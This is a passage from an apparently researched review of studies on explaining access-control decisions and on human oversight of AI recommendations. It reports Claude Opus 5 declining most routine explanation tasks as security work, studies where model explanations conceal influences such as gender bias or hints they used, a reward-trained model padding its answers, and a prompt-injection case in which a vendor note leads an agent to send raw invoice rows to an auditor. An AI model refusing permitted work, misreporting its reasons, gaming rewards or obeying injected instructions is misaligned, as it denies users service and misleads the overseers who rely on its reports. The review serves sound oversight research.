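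Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule improved the results of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. Arunkumar ran two models with both the extra sentence and reasoning switched on, and they reached 97% to 98% overall, and 84% to 90% when there were four or more reasons.

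The extra sentence also leads the model to cite irrelevant facts. Under that prompt, about a third of the facts that Llama-3.1-8B cited were not part of any reason for the denial. A requester who acts on such a list may fix things that did not contribute to the denial. When the model received the computed reasons, the irrelevant share fell to 13%.

A model given only the policy has to test every rule against the request, notice that several apply and work out which facts matter, whereas a model given the reasons just has to put them into sentences. Even that goes wrong sometimes, as the Llama column shows. Some of the shortfall for the smallest change comes from the scoring. In 2% to 8% of the explanations, the program that scored them missed a fact that the text named, and it gave no credit for a fact presented as advice rather than as a reason.

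Nine of the eleven small models did better when their explanations addressed the requester instead of the audit log and had no length limit. For the three models in the table, most of the improvement came from the extra length. When the limit of two to four sentences was kept, addressing the requester changed the results by at most four points.

### Following the advice to the letter

Recourse validity is a lenient measure, since an explanation gets credit if some change to the facts it cites would work. Arunkumar also tested the advice as written. A language model extracted each change an explanation proposed, and a program made exactly those changes to the request and reran the rules.

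When the prompt asked the three small models what the person needed to change, 81% to 86% of the explanations proposed a specific change. Following the proposal got the request approved in only 17% to 21% of cases. The advice worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation had passed the test of recourse validity, and almost never when it had failed. Even in explanations that passed, then, the model had often identified the right facts but suggested the wrong new values or left out part of the change.

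Thirteen models also wrote directly to the requester, and following their advice succeeded in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Arunkumar did not manually check the step that extracts proposed changes, so the exact figures may be somewhat off, but a few misread sentences could not explain so large a gap.

Arunkumar also used language models as stand-in readers and asked them which facts they would change after reading an explanation. The models chose facts that addressed the whole denial in 1% to 4% of trials after reading one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, after reading every reason. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they give no sign that a reader can easily guess what a partial explanation leaves out.

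### A true reason that the engine never used

A language model explaining a decision can also report the wrong rule. GlassGate's engine stops at the first rule that matches, and Arunkumar told the models this and gave them the rules. Five open models gave at least one complete and valid reason in 75% to 99% of their explanations, but they gave the reason of the rule that decided the request in only 36% to 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the deciding rule's reason in 95%.

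Those explanations correctly identified facts that were enough to block the request, but they were false as accounts of what the engine did, because it had stopped at a different rule. An auditor who used them to trace the effect of one rule would count the wrong denials. When the five open models gave only one reason, they most often chose the rule against writing to unknown domains, possibly because it sounds the most alarming. That rule had decided none of the requests in the sample.

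Reversing the order of the rules in the prompt changed no decisions, but it raised the share of explanations giving recourse from 32% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 87% for Haiku. An administrator who reorders the rules while tidying a policy file could therefore change the quality of the explanations without changing any decisions.

### Finding the reasons by experiment

For the GlassGate experiments in *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar and colleagues hid the rules from the models and let them investigate. Both papers are preprints, and they share an author, so neither is an independent check on the other.

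The model was given a request, the decision, and the possible values of each fact. On each of 30 turns, it could either submit an altered request to get the decision or name a set of facts to check whether they were sufficient to force the original decision. It then had to give a minimal sufficient reason. The task is similar to explaining a supplier's system that one can query but not read, though few suppliers would offer the second kind of query.

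The deletion algorithm solves every case with ten of those sufficiency questions. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact reason for 58% of 120 decisions, Claude Sonnet 5 for 50%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time but contained about two unnecessary facts on average.

Arunkumar and colleagues then added an instruction to keep removing facts as long as the remaining set was sufficient, which is the idea behind the deletion algorithm. Haiku's score rose to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%. Sonnet's hardly changed, at 51%, mostly because of formatting errors. In 55 of its 120 attempts, with or without the instruction, Sonnet replied twice in ordinary prose instead of the fixed format the software required, so the software recorded an empty answer. When Sonnet used the required format, its answer was exact more than 90% of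 the time.

One of Sonnet's failures was on the request to email credentials to a public web domain. The correct reason consists of the tool, the domain and the credentials. Sonnet tested whether the credentials and the domain were sufficient. They weren't, and adding the personal data didn't change the result. Sonnet never tested a set that included the tool, and it had submitted no answer after ten turns.

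Claude Opus 5 declined 99 of the 120 cases because it treated them as a security task. It got the other 21 exactly right, but those were easier than average, and Haiku and Sonnet each got 76% of them right. An organisation that needs an entry for every decision could not use a model that refuses to explain most of them, however good its other answers were.

A small model with four billion parameters, trained on 2,000 examples of the algorithm's working, scored 92% on GlassGate. On three public policies that it had not seen, it scored 48%, although 94% of its answers were still sufficient. The model had learned to make about ten checks, as GlassGate requires, and it made ten even on a policy with three facts. Haiku, with the added instruction and no special training, was exact on all 47 cases that both models attempted. A model trained the same way on public policies scored 92% on those policies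 and 28% on GlassGate.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for correct answers. Their first scoring scheme gave too much credit for sufficiency, and the model learned to pad its answers with unnecessary facts. Under a corrected scheme, accuracy on new cases ended about where it had started in one run and at 6% in a second run from a different starting point.

Language models were taught, with considerable effort, a procedure that a programmer could write in a few lines. An organisation that can test whether a set of facts is sufficient for a decision should use the deletion algorithm to select the facts and the language model only to write the sentence that states them.

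### Letting the model decide

Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, uses a language model to make the access decision itself. The system is Mistral 7B, an open model, fine-tuned on examples of access decisions. It reads a request and returns true or false, followed by a one-sentence explanation.

The examples concern a homework system with seven policies. For instance, only the author may submit homework, nobody may review their own work, and homework can't be graded until it has at least two reviews. A program generated 10,000 records, used the policies to determine the correct decision for each, and attached a written rationale. Zisad trained the model on a tenth of the records and reports that it made the right decision in 98.5% of test cases, compared with 14.5% for role-based rules and 58.5% for attribute-based rules.

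The comparison overstates the model's advantage. A program had computed the correct answers from the seven policies, so it would have scored 100%. The attribute-based rules scored zero on grading, where the condition is a minimum number of reviews. Attribute-based policies can easily test a number if somebody supplies it, so the zero probably reflects how the comparison was set up. At an error rate of 1.5%, a system handling 10,000 requests a day would make 150 wrong decisions daily.

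There is much less evidence about the explanations. Zisad describes them as clear and useful for audits and lists their quality among the things to evaluate, but reports no score for it. The paper prints seven examples, one for each kind of action.

In one example, a user asks to submit homework and the model denies the request with the explanation "Homework already submitted or user not the author." This doesn't specify which reason applies, and the file's name suggests that the user is the author. In another, a user asks to grade a file whose name suggests it has had two reviews, and the model's explanation is that grading requires at least two reviews. The file names may be misleading, but the printed requests contain only a user, an action and a resource, so they don't show whether anyone had already submitted the homework or how many reviews the other file had.

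Most of the seven explanations restate the general rule for the action. A lookup table with one sentence per action could have produced much the same text. Fluent sentences that match the policy are therefore very weak evidence of how the model reached its decision, though the explanations may still be faithful. Training on ready-made rationales teaches a model what a good explanation looks like, which is what worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

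### Whether a model's explanation reflects its reasons

Researchers have studied self-explanations more thoroughly on other kinds of decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

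Matton and colleagues turned this into a general measurement. They use a second language model to identify the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed. For each concept C in a question x, they estimate two quantities:

- **The causal effect, CE(x, C)**, is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when C changes, averaged over the alternative values of C. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
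- **The implied effect, EE(x, C)**, is how often the model's explanations present C as an influence.

The faithfulness of the explanations for x is the correlation, across its concepts, between causal effect (CE) and implied effect (EE). The correlation is high if the explanations often cite the concepts that matter and seldom cite the ones that don't. Gender in the nursing question has a large causal effect and an implied effect of zero, which lowers the correlation.

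Researchers tested explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released before 2025. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others made misleading claims about which medical evidence had affected an answer. Arunkumar cites similar findings from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that models that write out their reasoning can leave out hints they have used.

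Changing one concept at a time has the same weakness here as with written rules. If a model would deny the analyst's export for either fault alone, removing just one would not change the decision. Both faults would therefore have a causal effect of zero, and a faithful explanation that cited them would appear to cite two irrelevant faults.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allowed up to two characteristics to differ, and reached a more encouraging result. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one test, a model diagnoses a patient and explains the diagnosis. Other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised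 gain is

**(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)**

An observer who improves from 70% to 79%, for example, has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped with every model, by 11% to 37%. None of the cases involved access control, although an employee profile with a department, position and salary band looks much like an access request.

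Some of that benefit would come from any sensible explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining advantage, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, was consistent across model families and suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings. An advantage that small gives only limited support for treating an explanation as a record of why a request was denied.

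Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, also led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. A deployer who read only the first answer would have believed that the principle explained the choice, much as an employer might have accepted the stated reasons for choosing the nurse.

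The positive result and the hidden biases are compatible. An explanation can mention most of what drives a model's decisions, and so improve predictions of those decisions on average, while omitting the one influence an auditor is looking for.

### Whether the tests themselves work

Measures of faithfulness also need testing, which is difficult because nobody normally knows the real reasons for a model's answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by editing facts stored in models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and a second copy to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure should score it higher for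 the first.

They tested seven measures on four such tasks with two models. Some of the measures damage or rephrase the model's written reasoning to test whether the answer changes, while another compares the input words that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation. No measure consistently beat random choice, which would pick the faithful explanation half the time. The best measure, which paraphrases the reasoning, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. No measure did significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

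The lowest scores, two of which were close to zero, exaggerate how badly the measures performed. Those two measures give only coarse verdicts, so they often rate both explanations the same, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. Their edits also seem to have worked poorly on one task, so the explanation they treated as faithful may not always have been faithful. Most of the tests used models with seven to nine billion parameters, but trials with models of up to 72 billion showed no clear improvement.

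One measure that did badly was a simple form of the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues use. It scored explanations one at a time, whereas their version averages over thousands of related cases, so the poor result doesn't directly apply to theirs. But it is a good reason not to attach a faithfulness score to an individual denial. An average over thousands of cases may help an organisation choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the explanation the analyst received for her own denial is faithful.

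### What a deployer can check

If an engine makes the decisions, the deployer can check each explanation before anyone reads it:

1. Compute the reasons for the decision from the policy and the stored facts, and give them to the model.
2. Compare the facts in the model's text with that list, and reject the text if it omits a reason or adds one.
3. If the text proposes a change, apply exactly that change to the stored request and run the engine again.
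4. If the text fails, send a fixed message that a program fills in from the list.

The first step matters most because it gives the later ones something to check against. When a model infers the reasons itself, an incomplete explanation reads just as well as a complete one, and someone has to work out the reasons anyway to find what is missing. If a policy is too large for the deployer to work out the reasons, the deployer can at least supply every rule that matched and state when the list may be incomplete. The comparison in the second step is easiest if the model must return the facts it cites as a separate list, although someone should still confirm that the list matches the prose.

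If the model makes the decisions, the deployer can rerun it but has no independent list of reasons. The deployer can test the explanation by changing the request and checking whether the decision changes. In the analyst's case, the deployer would submit versions with current training, with a managed laptop and with both, several times each because the model may not always give the same answer. The deployer should also vary facts that ought to be irrelevant, such as her name or office. If changing one of those facts changes the decision, an explanation that omits it is incomplete. Finding no such omission is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because the test covers only the variations that somebody thought to try.

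These experiments need the exact model version, the instructions it received and the original request. A supplier may withdraw the model before an audit. The experiments also do not show whether the decision followed the organisation's policy. If the policy is definite enough to label training examples, as it was for LLMAC, an engine can enforce it, and the model can be limited to writing up the results.

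## Controlled experiments on explanations and human overrides

A deployer can check that an explanation is accurate before an operator reads it. But even an accurate explanation may not help the operator catch more of the system's mistakes, so researchers test this by experiment. They show volunteers a series of cases, each with an AI system's recommendation, give some volunteers an explanation as well, and compare the decisions. The cases below involve used cars, students and news claims rather than access requests, but like an access reviewer, each volunteer must decide whether to accept or overrule a recommendation.

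### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

A yes-or-no case can end in four ways.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation was right** | correct outcome | wrong outcome (needless override) |
| **Recommendation was wrong** | wrong outcome (overreliance) | correct outcome (corrective override) |

Total accuracy combines the two correct outcomes. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that people accept, and c the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. Then:

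**accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c**

When a system is usually right, accuracy depends mostly on how often reviewers accept its right recommendations. Suppose 900 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are right. Without explanations, reviewers accept 90% of the right recommendations and reject 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and reject 35% of the wrong ones.

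| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 | 855 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 65 |
| **Correct outcomes** | **850** | **890** |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, but the reviewers catch five fewer errors. Accuracy would have risen slightly even if the explanations had stopped them from catching any errors, because they accepted 855 right recommendations, which is more than the original total of 850 correct decisions.

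With explanations, the reviewers agree with the system more often but are no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Without explanations, they accept 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of incorrect ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 95% and 65%, which is the same gap. Without any review, 900 outcomes would have been correct.

The explanations prevent 45 needless overrides but also five corrective ones, so they do net harm if a missed error is more than nine times as harmful as a needless override. In the finance department, a needless override might delay an analyst for an afternoon, while a missed error might release the file to someone who should never have it.

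Asking reviewers whether they trust the system won't reveal any of this. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), which pools earlier studies, found that explainability and trust tend to rise together. But trust could rise just as easily in reviewers who had stopped catching errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that also measured people's behaviour. The studies' interventions, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six.

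### Used cars and the effect of more detail

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report all four outcomes in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to decide whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, each with photographs, technical data and a recommendation from GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that 75% of the recommendations were right.

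Half the participants received a written explanation with each recommendation. An independently chosen half saw the overall recommendation along with two separate verdicts, one that the model had reached from the photographs and one from the technical data.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
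| Overall recommendation only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to accept more of the correct advice. Corrective overrides fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.515). The separate verdicts also increased acceptance of correct advice, but with them the drop in corrective overrides was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

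Participants with neither aid made the right decision in 61.8% of cases, and those with both did so in 66.9%. They would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice. About two-thirds of all overrides rejected correct advice.

The study found no significant difference in corrective overrides, but this is fairly weak evidence that explanations have no effect on them. Only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, which left about 480 decisions to correct in the group with explanations and 480 in the group without. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35%, as in the invented example, is the customary standard and would require roughly 1,500 such decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. The study's confidence interval runs from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about four, so a large improvement in catching errors is unlikely, at least for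 this task.

The effect of the separate verdicts came from the listings where the two verdicts agreed. On those, participants who could see the agreement overrode 25.0% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% for those who couldn't. Where the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement made almost no difference. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. The two verdicts also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake.

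An access-review product could mislead people in a similar way. Two green icons beside a permission look like two pieces of evidence, even if the software computed both from the same outdated personnel record.

### When people change their minds

Participants in the used-car study saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell from the results who was persuaded by it and who already agreed with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each case, participants made one prediction before seeing the AI's advice and another afterwards. Each participant saw 15 cases, and the AI was right in 11.

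Some participants received no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted most, presented as a bar chart, a written description or highlighting in the student's record.

When the system's suggestion contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the system's 73%. Bar charts and written descriptions made participants more likely to switch, while highlighting had no clear effect.

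Written descriptions had the most striking effect on people with no previous experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the suggestion was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). Spillner and colleagues compared these subgroups only descriptively, in an analysis they call exploratory, and the exact percentages may not hold in another sample.

The researchers changed their planned analysis after an attention check produced a surprising result. They had hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of the participants who saw it did not follow it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, and participants generally spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that disagreed.

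Reviewers may therefore barely read an explanation of a recommendation they already favour. If the reviewer and the system have made the same mistake, the explanation might contain a clue to it, but the reviewer has little reason to look for it.

### Fact-checking with the evidence to hand

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false with a certainty score, and participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on to check it.

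One group received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The control group received text that only restated the verdict and the score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points, compared with 10 to 12 points in the used-car study. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts. Participants reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions and on the explanations in 52%.

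The experiment didn't test whether evidence works where explanations don't, because every participant had access to the documents and there was no comparison group without them. The AI was also wrong about half the claims, which gave participants more reason for doubt than a system that is usually right. Choosing "do more research" is easier than overriding the AI because it doesn't commit anyone to the opposite answer. An access reviewer who could postpone any difficult decision might seem equally discerning.

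Explanations reduced how often participants opened all the documents, from 83% of cases in the control group to 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Participants seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if a summary left out the document that mattered.

### Earlier experiments and pooled results

These results fit an earlier pattern. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that previous studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI outperformed both people working alone and the best human-AI team. They therefore tested a system about as accurate as its users, on three datasets. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the benefit and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was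 correct.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs, including one that asked for the user's own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people liked them less. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Deciding first only partly prevents overreliance, because Spillner and colleagues' participants also decided first and still followed a third of the wrong suggestions that contradicted their initial decisions.

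Individual experiments differ too much to give a general answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

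The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). One experiment in their collection shows both effects with similar interfaces and a system that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
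| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The analysts suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That would explain why the hotel group was less accurate than the AI alone, while the bird group became more accurate with the AI's help.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), an analysis of studies on explainable AI (XAI), found that explanations added only a small benefit to AI advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others.

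The other analysis looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in 2024, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, explanations from the AI were associated with a larger improvement over people alone (p = 0.002).

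This association is weak evidence that explanations improve oversight. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that an apparent effect of one feature may come from others that tend to accompany it. The comparison is also with people who had no AI, so performance would rise in the same way if explanations merely persuaded people to accept more advice from a system better than they were. All three analyses pool overall performance, so none can show whether explanations increase corrective overrides.

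### Whether cheap checking explains the mixed results

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to help because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation, and most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

A maze is an exception because, although finding the way out may take minutes, anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. But nobody can verify a prediction that a student will drop out by reading which grades influenced it.

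*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test whether people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for doing well. All three affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

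These experiments are the most direct tests of the account here, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and observed what people did. It is much easier to apply the account after an explanation has failed, when almost anyone can find a reason why it was hard to verify. Mishra and colleagues, for example, suggest that their explanations failed to improve error-catching because they described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. That is plausible, but they did not measure how easily participants could check the advice.

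The fact-checking study is also consistent with the account, since participants had documents to check and distinguished fairly well between right and wrong verdicts. The study would have been a proper test of the account if some participants had been unable to open the documents.

Even when checking is easy, readers have to want to do it. Most people missed Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction, although it took only seconds to read. Rewards for accuracy can help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Participants who earned such rewards relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. The experiments tested advice without explanations, but they suggest that low stakes in the laboratory could make people look more compliant than they would be at work.

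On this account, verifying the explanation for an access decision is different from verifying the decision itself. For example, a reviewer can easily confirm what percentage of a user's peers have a permission, but that doesn't settle whether this user needs it. If the explanation is that the user's training has lapsed, the reviewer can ask the training department and may find that the record is wrong.

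When a system decides by written rules, rerunning the engine verifies the computation but not the inputs. If Fok and Weld are right, the most useful explanation would link each fact that forced the decision to its source record, so that the operator could check it with one click. This is an inference from experiments with mazes and news claims, and it still needs to be tested with access reviewers.

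### Misleading and empty explanations

If people agree with an AI simply because it comes with an explanation, a bad explanation should persuade them nearly as well as a good one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model, including an "extreme persuasion" version. Participants relied on the AI more when they had explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change, although participants took much longer with the extreme version.

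The text in that study was persuasive but not necessarily false. Research on false explanations suggests that people often try to make sense of them. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of visual decisions, by Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in which most participants who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the decision. Misleading visual cues tended to persuade people more than errors in text, and wrong pictures combined with wrong text could doubly mislead them. When the picture and the text conflicted, people became more likely to question the AI.

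Empty explanations have less consistent effects. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which explanations with no useful content could increase trust. The control text in the fact-checking experiment was also empty, only repeating the verdict and the certainty score. Participants rated it less helpful than real explanations, but they accepted wrong verdicts about as often with it (36%) as with an explanation of the verdict (39%) or of the uncertainty (32%). With the control text, they also opened more of the documents, which may have made up for the missing explanation.

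An explanation can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages. A reviewer's certainty or a favourable rating in a user survey is therefore poor evidence that the explanation helped.

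### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments had no special expertise. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the used-car study excluded professional dealers. Trained operators might catch more errors because they know the work, or fewer because they are used to the system being right.

Chen and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each group gave a wrong answer.

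| | Tutors, AI wrong | Online group, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Online group, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Advice only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Advice with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |

The first row shows why an experiment needs a group without advice. Both groups got more than half of these cases wrong even without AI advice, because the model tended to fail on cases that people also found difficult. Counting every shared error as overreliance would greatly exaggerate the harm done by the advice.

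Across both groups, written reasons led participants to agree with wrong advice more often and reject right advice less often. Accuracy did not change significantly. Participants also took about 10 to 12 seconds per case instead of 6 or 7.

The tutors followed less of the wrong advice than the online group but rejected more of the right advice, so their training seems to have made them more sceptical without making them much more discerning. Their overall accuracy was lower, 71.2% compared with 74.7%. The tutors were 22 on average and were no more accurate than the online group without AI, so their results may not predict how an administrator who has managed the same systems for ten years would respond. In the used-car study, by contrast, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice.

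An experiment with volunteers can still show that an explanation caused a change in behaviour, because the researchers randomly assign who sees it. The results above are enough to reject any general claim that adding an explanation makes human oversight effective, but they don't show what share of errors a particular organisation's operators will catch.

One reason is that laboratory systems fail often, in 20% to 50% of cases in the main experiments here. Operators whose system fails once in a hundred cases may stop expecting errors. They may also face a long queue, whereas participants in the used-car study had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. But operators can telephone a requester's manager, and they may learn over months which recommendations tend to be wrong. Participants in the used-car and student studies never found out whether their decisions were correct.

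An organisation could measure its own rate of corrective overrides by adding test cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong and randomly choosing which reviewers see explanations. It would have to keep the test cases from taking effect, so that nobody received access by mistake. The number of cases needed depends on how small a change it wants to detect. If the decisions were independent, about 95 wrong recommendations in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in corrective overrides from 40% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,500 in each group, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

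## Studies of people who review access requests, policies and fraud cases

Some researchers have studied people approving an AI agent's actions, auditing cloud policies, setting file permissions or deciding whether a payment is fraudulent. These tasks are much closer to access review than those given to volunteers who judged used cars or news claims. The fraud experiments come closest, because the participants were professional fraud analysts working on real transactions.

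### Approving an AI agent's actions

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

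Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny requests like this one. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. In two-thirds of those unsafe requests, only the earlier steps revealed the problem. The volunteers worked in groups of 20, and each group used a different interface:

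- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact tool, file and recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event, in order of time.
- The linked view showed the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant events to the pending action and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two.

In the invoice case, the linked view showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file containing those rows to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the effect with the instruction about summary totals.

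| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The groups in the last two rows had the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts were organised. Volunteers with the linked view approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, and those with the log approved 39. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The linked view probably helped, but it may have made no difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they do not say whether they assigned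 people to the groups at random.

Supplying the facts at all has a much clearer effect. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is also to be expected, because someone who can't see what went into report.csv can't know that it contains raw rows.

That information takes time to read. At the median speeds, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the conventional prompt, 1 hour 51 minutes with the linked view and 2 hours 9 minutes with the log. A reviewer with a long queue might well start skimming.

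The volunteers with the linked view approved legitimate requests 62 percentage points more often than unsafe ones, whereas the used-car buyers accepted right advice only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The linked view may have helped people tell the requests apart because it showed them the restriction and the events that broke it, while the car explanations described how a model had produced its advice. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

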